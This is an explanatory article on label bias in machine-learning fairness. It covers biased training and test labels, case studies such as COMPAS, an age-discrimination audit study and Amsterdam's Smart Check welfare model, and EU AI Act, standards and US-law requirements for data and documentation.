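Developers usually can't get the flip rates from the biased data. Sharma and Deshpande give the relation between the recorded and true rates of positive labels:

recorded rate = e + (1 − e − f) × true rate

The true rate, e and f are all unknown, and one equation can't determine all three. Even if e is zero, a recorded rate of 40% qualified may reflect a true rate of 40% with no mistakes, 50% with f at 20%, or 60% with f at 33%. Separating applicants by type of CV doesn't help, because the same equation applies to each type. Recorded rates of 72% for strong CVs and 40% for average ones may be correct, or the true rates may be 90% and 50%, with staff missing a fifth of the qualified people in each group.

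Hardt and colleagues proved a related limit on tests that use only outcomes, groups and scores. They described two worlds in which these three things follow exactly the same pattern. In one world, the best score for predicting repayment uses a person's group directly, while in the other it uses only income. An auditor cannot use any such test to determine which world the data came from.

An extra assumption can make it possible to determine the flip rates. Blum and Stangl can calculate f from the groups' recorded rates only because they assume that the true rates are equal. If some applicants are known to be qualified, the share of them whom staff failed gives f, provided that staff treated everyone else the same way. Checking a random sample against gold labels requires weaker assumptions.

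## Can a fix be tested when the test labels are biased too?

After trying to correct a model, developers usually test it on examples set aside from the same data, so the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. As in the example of groups A and B, a model that copies the staff's mistakes then gets a perfect score, and one that avoids them scores worse.

This helps explain why researchers often report a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), who present the *ABCFair* system for comparing fairness methods, call the trade-off unsurprising when the training and test labels are both biased.

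Fairness scores can be misleading too. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) gives a made-up example of a model that screens job applicants. According to the labels, 100 younger and 100 older applicants should not get an interview, but the model approves 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones. Suppose the employer had wrongly invited 20 other younger applicants and wrongly rejected 20 of the 100 older ones, and the model approved 15 people in each of these groups of 20.

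| | Younger, recorded labels | Older, recorded labels | Younger, correct labels | Older, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should not get an interview | 100 | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| Of those, approved by the model | 30 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 20% | 37.5% | 6.25% |

The model's decisions don't change, but the gap between the groups is 10 percentage points when measured against the recorded labels and about 31 when measured against the correct ones.

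### A measured gap that shrinks as the true gap grows

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* uses 30,000 photos of faces to show the problem. In segmentation, a model marks which pixels belong to an object, and the label is a mask of the correct pixels. The researchers shrank the masks for some of the women, left the men's unchanged and trained models on the result. They scored each model by how much its masks overlapped with the labels.

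When the share of women with shrunken masks rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men's and women's scores fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the damaged test labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the original masks. At 75%, the model had probably learned to draw women's masks too small, so its errors matched those in the test labels. When only half of the women's masks were damaged, it still drew most of them at about the right size, and the damaged test labels made it look worse than it was.

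The researchers also tested corrections after shrinking half of the women's masks. A penalty for violating equalized odds, calculated from the damaged labels, left the true gap at 5.7 points, compared with 5.5 without it. Another method learned each group's labelling style and then drew every mask in the men's style, which cut the gap to 0.5 points. To use this method, someone must choose the group with the more reliable labels. The researchers knew which group that was, and could check the outcome, because they had damaged the labels themselves.

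### How much hidden crime would change the verdict on COMPAS?

Nobody has a correct set of labels for crime. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) therefore used a sensitivity analysis in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* to calculate how wrong arrest labels would have to be to change a conclusion drawn from them.

They applied it to a dispute about COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. Both sides measured reoffending by arrests rather than by crimes committed.

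Fogliato and colleagues assumed that police had caught every Black defendant who reoffended but had missed some white defendants who did. This is a simplification, and the important thing is how many more offenders go uncaught in one group than in the other. The evidence for such a difference is strongest for drug crimes. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crimes, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor.

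If 4% of the white defendants had reoffended undetected, COMPAS could fail the calibration test, depending on their scores. At 7%, it would fail whatever their scores. It would fail a second version of the test with only 20 undetected reoffenders if they all had a score of 8 out of 10, where the two groups' rearrest rates already differed most. When the researchers limited how many could be at any one score, it took 30 for COMPAS to fail. In these cases, white defendants would be more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with the same score, so the tool would be treating Black defendants too harshly.

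Undetected offences can also make a calibrated tool look biased. The researchers built a risk tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk. If 6.9% of the white offenders who committed new crimes had escaped arrest, the tool could have been calibrated.

A common response to ProPublica is that the gap in false positive rates only reflects the higher rearrest rate of Black defendants. To test this, Fogliato and colleagues assumed that both groups reoffended equally often, which would mean that 12% of the white defendants reoffended without being rearrested. In most of their scenarios, the gaps between the groups grew.

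As a simplified example, suppose police rearrest 40 of 100 white defendants, and the tool had rated 14 of the other 60 high-risk. The false positive rate is 23%, the same as for white defendants in the COMPAS data. Now suppose 12 of those 60 reoffended without being caught. If the tool had rated six of the 12 high-risk, it wrongly rated only 8 of the 48 people who didn't reoffend high-risk, or 17%. The rate for Black defendants was already higher and hasn't changed, so the gap widens. If the tool had instead rated all 12 low-risk, the white rate would be 14 out of 48, or 29%, and the gap would narrow. But the tool would also have missed more white offenders than the record shows. It already missed white offenders more often than Black ones, so that gap would widen. Fogliato and colleagues proved that hidden offences among white defendants can't narrow both gaps at once.

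These results show that conclusions about COMPAS are fragile, but they don't show which conclusions are right. The analysis makes almost no assumptions about who escapes arrest, so the range of possible results is often very wide. For white defendants, the AUC of COMPAS was about 0.69 when measured against arrests. If 12% of them were hidden offenders, the AUC for actual crime could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.84.

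### Keeping better labels for the test

If better labels exist, a developer can train a model on the biased labels and test it on the better ones. Researchers often create both sets by treating existing labels as correct and adding errors to a copy, as in many of the experiments described earlier. In *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, Lenders (2024) objects that researchers may build the same assumptions into the simulated bias as into their method, which would make the method look better than it is.

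Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, collected real biased labels. They took records of high school students' habits and whether each student had passed a course, then showed people descriptions of the students without the results and asked them to estimate how well each one had done. The estimates were biased against boys. The usual evaluation measures how much a fairness method reduces the gap between groups and how closely its predictions still match the biased labels. Some methods did well on this evaluation but less well when tested on the students' real results.

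The participants were guessing for an experiment, so their bias may differ from that of people making real decisions. Defrance and colleagues, who reused the data, note that the real results probably contain some bias too, and that datasets with two sets of labels are rare and often small. This one covers 856 students. If a developer tested on a fifth of them and half of those were boys, an accuracy of 75% for boys would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between many fixes.

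### Fictitious job applicants

Employers rarely have a second, better label for the people they turned down. Audit studies avoid this problem by sending employers fictional applications that match except for a trait such as age. If the older applicants get fewer replies, the reason is either their age or chance.

Sariola and colleagues used an audit study published in 2019 by Neumark, Burn and Button, who had sent 40,208 CVs to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, security and cleaning in 11 US cities. The applicants were aged about 30, 50 or 65. Employers called back 18% fewer of the middle group and 35% fewer of the oldest group than of the youngest. Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups, which had a callback rate of 14%, compared with 19% for the younger applicants.

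In ordinary hiring records, an analyst can't say how large the gap should be, because one group may be better qualified. Here the CVs were comparable by design, so without discrimination the rates should be equal. That shows how many labels to change but not which ones. To choose them, Sariola and colleagues estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chances:

1. Train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict callbacks from the CV and the applicant's age group.
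2. For each CV, predict the chance of a callback twice, once as if the applicant were younger and once as if older. The difference is the estimated effect of being younger.
3. Change one younger applicant's callback to a rejection and one older applicant's rejection to a callback, choosing the people whose outcomes were most likely to depend on age.
4. Repeat until both groups have the same callback rate.

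They compared this repair with a common method that equalises the training data by deleting randomly chosen older applicants who got no callback. Every model approved the 16% of test applicants with the highest scores. The table shows the younger group's false positive rate minus the older group's, for random forests. A positive number means the model wrongly approves younger applicants more often, and so discriminates against older ones. A negative number means the opposite.

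| Training data | Test labels | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +0.038 |
| Equalised | Original | −0.031 |
| Equalised | Repaired | +0.042 |
| Repaired | Repaired | +0.017 |

When tested on the original labels, a model trained on equalised data seems to overcorrect and favour older applicants, but on the repaired labels, a model trained in the same way still discriminates against them. In the original test data, some older applicants are labelled as rejected only because of their age. If the model approves those people, the test counts them as false positives, so the model appears too generous to the older group.

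Repairing the training labels as well reduced the gap by 60%, from 0.042 to 0.017, while the AUC fell by about 1 percentage point. The pattern was similar for neural networks, but the gaps were larger. After equalising, their gap on the repaired labels was 0.095.

The researchers then roughly doubled the discrimination by removing older applicants who had received callbacks. The random forest trained on equalised data now had a gap of −0.038 on the original test labels and +0.133 on the repaired ones. With repaired training labels, the gap was 0.049.

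Real applicants also differ in ways that audit studies rule out. To imitate this, the researchers selected CVs so that 90% of the younger applicants and 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that raised the chance of a callback. The equalised random forest's gap was about −0.08 on the original labels and +0.145 on the repaired ones. This result is harder to interpret because, if Spanish is useful in the job, the younger group in this sample deserves more callbacks, and a repair that forces equal rates is no longer clearly right.

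The 60% reduction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same method repaired both the training and the test labels. A model that learned the method's choices would do well on the test even if some of those choices were wrong. The study also doesn't report how the untreated model scored on the repaired labels, so it can't show whether equalising the data helped. Another problem is that the published procedure selects the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect of age, who are the people whose rejections had least to do with age. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but if the program did the same, it changed the wrong labels.

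The swing from −0.031 to +0.042 is also puzzlingly large. Closing a gap between 19% and 14% requires changing only about 3% of the younger group's labels and 1.6% of the older group's. Even if the model had approved all of those people, the gap in false positive rates could have moved by at most about 0.055, less than the reported 0.073. Some other difference between the two tests must have contributed. The change is in the expected direction, but the exact figures need confirming.

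CVs also predicted callbacks poorly, with an AUC of about 0.58 for the random forest, so the estimates of how age affected each individual are probably rough. The results come from a single dataset about one kind of discrimination. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of who would have done the job well, since the applicants were fictitious.

### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

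Amsterdam tested a correction on real people. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of faulty applications and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers did.

The model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The label was whether a case had been "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports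 write that more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. These were selective labels, since they covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate.

The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for people with and without Dutch nationality:

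| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch people were about 30% more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. By the last measure, the model was less accurate when it flagged Dutch people.

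To correct this, the city changed the weights of the training examples, much as in reweighing. It gave investigation-worthy cases more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less weight otherwise, and did the reverse for the other cases. In the next test, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for it. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city, warned that the new weights might also leave smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, worse off.

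Before the live pilot, the city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. This time Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men, whereas the first version had been biased against men.

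Accounts of the model's overall performance differ. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of one uncovering a problem barely changed. The journalists suspect the city set the threshold for flagging too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data in which half the cases were suspicious. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method, but its bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists say the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

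Nobody has established why the bias reversed, and chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged 18.3% of them. That difference of 3.3 percentage points would be slightly smaller than its margin of error, about 3.6 points.

The test labels are another possible cause, because the city relied on investigators to decide which flags were wrong. Suppose the model wrongly flags 20 out of 100 people in each of two groups, and investigators mistakenly uphold eight of those flags in the first group and two in the second. The city will count 12 wrongful flags in the first group and 18 in the second, and will conclude that the model is biased against the second group, even though the model treats both groups alike and the investigators are harsher on the first. Changing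 the model's weights to equalise the two counts would create a bias.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The council later agreed. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had called for this in March 2022, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on development and €35,000 on a consultancy.

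Screening went back to the caseworkers. The city's analysis had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, though that analysis also depended on investigators' verdicts. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that returning to the old process was also a decision, since that process has its own biases. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city promised a report on bias in its human decisions but has postponed it several times.

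## What do laws, standards and documentation ask of data management?

Amsterdam chose to test Smart Check for bias, but the European Union's 2024 AI Act will make such checks compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Systems that assess welfare claims are also high-risk. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list, so these rules don't cover most hate speech classifiers.

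### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 covers the data that providers, meaning the companies or public bodies that develop a system or have it developed, use to train and test it. The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 10*. Six of the matters that providers must manage bear directly on labels:

| Clause | What the provider must deal with | A problem this could catch |
|---|---|---|
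| 2(b) | Where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone first collected it | Hospital bills reused as a measure of illness |
| 2(c) | Data preparation, including annotation, labelling and aggregation | A majority vote that overrides one group's answers |
| 2(d) | Assumptions about what the data measure and represent | Arrests treated as crimes |
| 2(f) | Possible biases likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination | Staff who wrongly fail more qualified people in one group |
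| 2(g) | Measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | The same errors left in place after someone finds them |
| 2(h) | Gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance | No repayment records for rejected applicants |

Clause 2(d) comes closest to distinguishing a label from the construct it is meant to measure. It would have required the developers of the health algorithm to state their assumption that medical cost represents medical need, which a reviewer could then have questioned. But the clause doesn't explicitly require evidence that an assumption is true. Clause 2(f) covers bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes the feedback loops found in predictive policing and lending.

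Paragraph 3 requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. It's unclear what counts as an error. For example, medical costs can match the hospital's bills exactly and still be poor labels for a system meant to find the sickest patients. The reference to the intended purpose favours the stricter reading, under which those labels would count as errors.

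Article 10 does not define bias, choose a measure of fairness, set a maximum gap between groups or require gold labels. In the worked example of groups A and B, a provider would find the gap in true positive rates only by rechecking the applicants, but it could say that it had examined the data for bias without doing so. The article also doesn't list which groups to compare, and Amsterdam's experience with parents shows that correcting one gap can widen another that nobody has checked.

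If developers write a system's rules by hand instead of training a model, Article 10 applies only to the test data. Covering the test data would still matter in a case like St George's, where the school tested its hand-tuned program against the assessors' biased decisions.

### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these clauses on labelling and bias without changing them. For stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

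Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a CV-screening model in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 10 applying to its labels. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

### Permission to use sensitive data

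To calculate flip rates for each group, a developer needs to know who belongs to it. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't special categories, so a developer can check for bias against women or older people under the ordinary rules for personal data.

A developer without data on ethnicity could guess it from names, but wrong guesses hide part of the bias. Suppose staff wrongly failed 5% of the qualified people in group A and 20% of those in group B, and the groups have equally many qualified people. If the guess is wrong for a fifth of each group, the measured rates are:

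people guessed to be in A: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

people guessed to be in B: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%

The gap looks like 9 percentage points when it is really 15.

The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. The 2026 regulation moved this permission from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The developer of a hate speech classifier could therefore rely on it. The regulation gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. Article 4a does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias. It already applies, so providers can start checking their data before the duties in Article 10 begin.

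An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to do the job.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
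- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

These limits protect people, since a leaked file of their religions or illnesses could do great harm, but some of the limits may make bias harder to find. The ban on access by other parties could shut out independent researchers like those who exposed the health algorithm's bias. Deleting the data early could also hide later problems. Smart Check's bias reversed from one test to the next, and a developer who had deleted the sensitive data after the first correction would have had to collect it again to notice such a change.

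Even with permission to use ethnicity data, an employer that never asked applicants about their ethnicity would still have to ask, and some would refuse to answer. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cautions that having such data doesn't always make it possible to build a system that doesn't discriminate. For instance, if the labels are wrong, a comparison of groups may give false reassurance even when the ethnicity data are perfect.

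### European and international standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 10 leaves out. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply. A weak standard on bias could therefore protect a provider whose labels were poor.

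CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. By late October 2026, the Official Journal had listed only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The two that matter most for labels were still in development.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18283 | Assessing and treating bias in data and models | Draft dated November 2026 |
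| prEN 18284 | Dataset quality, including correctness and representativeness | In development |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for AI providers | Listed in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treating unwanted bias in models that classify or predict numbers | Published in 2024 as a technical specification |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Processes for ensuring data quality | Published in 2024; European consultation closed in April 2025 |
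| ISO/IEC TS 26312 | Bias in AI used by health care organisations | Proposed project in February 2026 |

The bias standard's scope could leave out a badly chosen label. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the draft as covering bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the specification is to predict medical cost, a model that does so accurately might seem to have no unwanted bias, even if it overlooks many sick Black patients. The scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, which may rule out such a narrow reading. The final text should settle this question, which is probably the most important thing to check when it appears.

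Outsiders have few chances to influence that text. ETUC, a trade union confederation, notes in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) that drafts in progress are confidential. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI standards could skip the final vote if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this procedure, in which the committee leaves any comments from the consultation for the standard's next version. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

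The international documents, from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, carry less legal weight. CEN and CENELEC have adopted ISO/IEC TS 12791, but *Standardised bias*, an article on the standards bodies' role, stresses that it is a specification, not a standard. The health care project is unusual in naming labelling bias as a separate problem. Companies may also be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI. ETUC's newsletter notes that this standard isn't meant to be harmonised under the AI Act, so certification won't create a presumption that a company's data meet Article 10.

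### How US law limits corrections by group

US employment law prohibits two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes a group, without a good enough job-related reason. A model trained on biased labels can cause disparate impact, and an employer who corrects this by treating the groups differently may commit disparate treatment.

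Using different score thresholds for different groups carries the clearest legal risk. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-off scores, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a model's score counts as an employment test score, an employer can't require 70 for men and 60 for women, even if the lower threshold would give qualified women the same chance of approval as qualified men.

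In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city had thrown out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination against the firefighters who had passed, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. But the court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

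That distinction suggests that corrections are safer when developers make them early and apply them to everyone. Predicting illness instead of cost requires no information about a patient's race, and an employer can have experts recheck a random sample of all past decisions under one set of rules. Massaging is harder to defend, because the developer uses sex or race to choose whose labels to change. Reweighing falls in between, because it uses group membership in training but the finished model can treat two identical applications the same way. *Ricci* concerned exam results and doesn't settle how courts should treat training data.

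Common tests for disparate impact can also miss label bias. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it was below four fifths of the highest rate of any group. In the example of groups A and B, the model approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B. That ratio is exactly four fifths, so the model would pass despite rejecting ten qualified people from group B. Testing is also harder for lenders, because federal rules have generally barred them from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as home loans.

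Federal enforcement has moved away from disparate impact. In an executive order of April 2025, the president told agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Job applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Employers therefore came under less federal pressure to look for biased labels, but the restrictions on correcting them by group stayed in place.

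### What a useful record of labels contains

Whichever law applies, people need to know how a label was produced to judge it. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet that answers standard questions about why and how the dataset was created, including who collected the data and how much they were paid. In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, which describe the people who produced the text and, separately, the people who annotated it.

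The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe where their training data came from and how they selected and labelled it. They keep this description in a technical file for the authorities and don't have to publish it. The 2026 regulation lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, use a simplified form.

A datasheet can answer every question and still be of little use. The table shows two ways to describe the same made-up collection of posts:

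| Question | Uninformative entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| What should the label record? | Toxicity | Whether a post breaks the platform's rules of March 2026, attached with the examples shown to annotators |
| Who decided? | Crowdworkers | 400 US crowdworkers recruited online, of whom 20 said they speak African American English |
| What did they earn? | A fair wage | 5 cents a post; the typical post took 20 seconds, or about $9 an hour |
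| How did the developer combine the answers? | Majority vote | Majority of five; the file includes all five answers with a code for each annotator |
| How accurate are the labels? | Annotators agreed 94% of the time | A panel rechecked 400 harmless posts in each dialect; annotators had wrongly flagged 12% in African American English and 3% in standard English |

Pay matters because it can reward annotators for rushing. At 5 cents a post, an annotator who spends 10 seconds on each instead of 20 earns $18 an hour instead of $9. Individual answers matter because later users can combine them differently, or check whether the vote overrode a particular group. For records of past decisions, the entry should also list who made the decisions and which people have no recorded outcome. A developer could add a Data Bias Profile, but it doesn't show whether any label is wrong, so it can't replace the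 last row of the table.

### Do people fill in the records, and does it help?

Many dataset creators leave out the details that matter most for label bias. *Web(er) of Hate* surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that more than half had no information about who the annotators were. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou found similar gaps in 2024 in more than 7,000 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. Popular datasets had much more complete pages than obscure ones. The section on considerations for using the data, where a warning about bias would normally go, had the least text of any standard section.

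Some evidence suggests that datasheets help people notice problems. In a 2021 study, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while they worked with it. The eleven who also received a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The study was small, and it measured what the engineers said about the data, not whether their models treated people more fairly.

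Noticing a problem in a dataset may not change what developers do. ImageNet's creators publicly explained why they had cleaned up its categories of people, yet almost all the later models in Luccioni and Crawford's survey used the old version. Some developers may not have known about the cleanup, and a datasheet would help with that. Others may have used the old version so that they could compare their results with those of older models, which a datasheet would not change.
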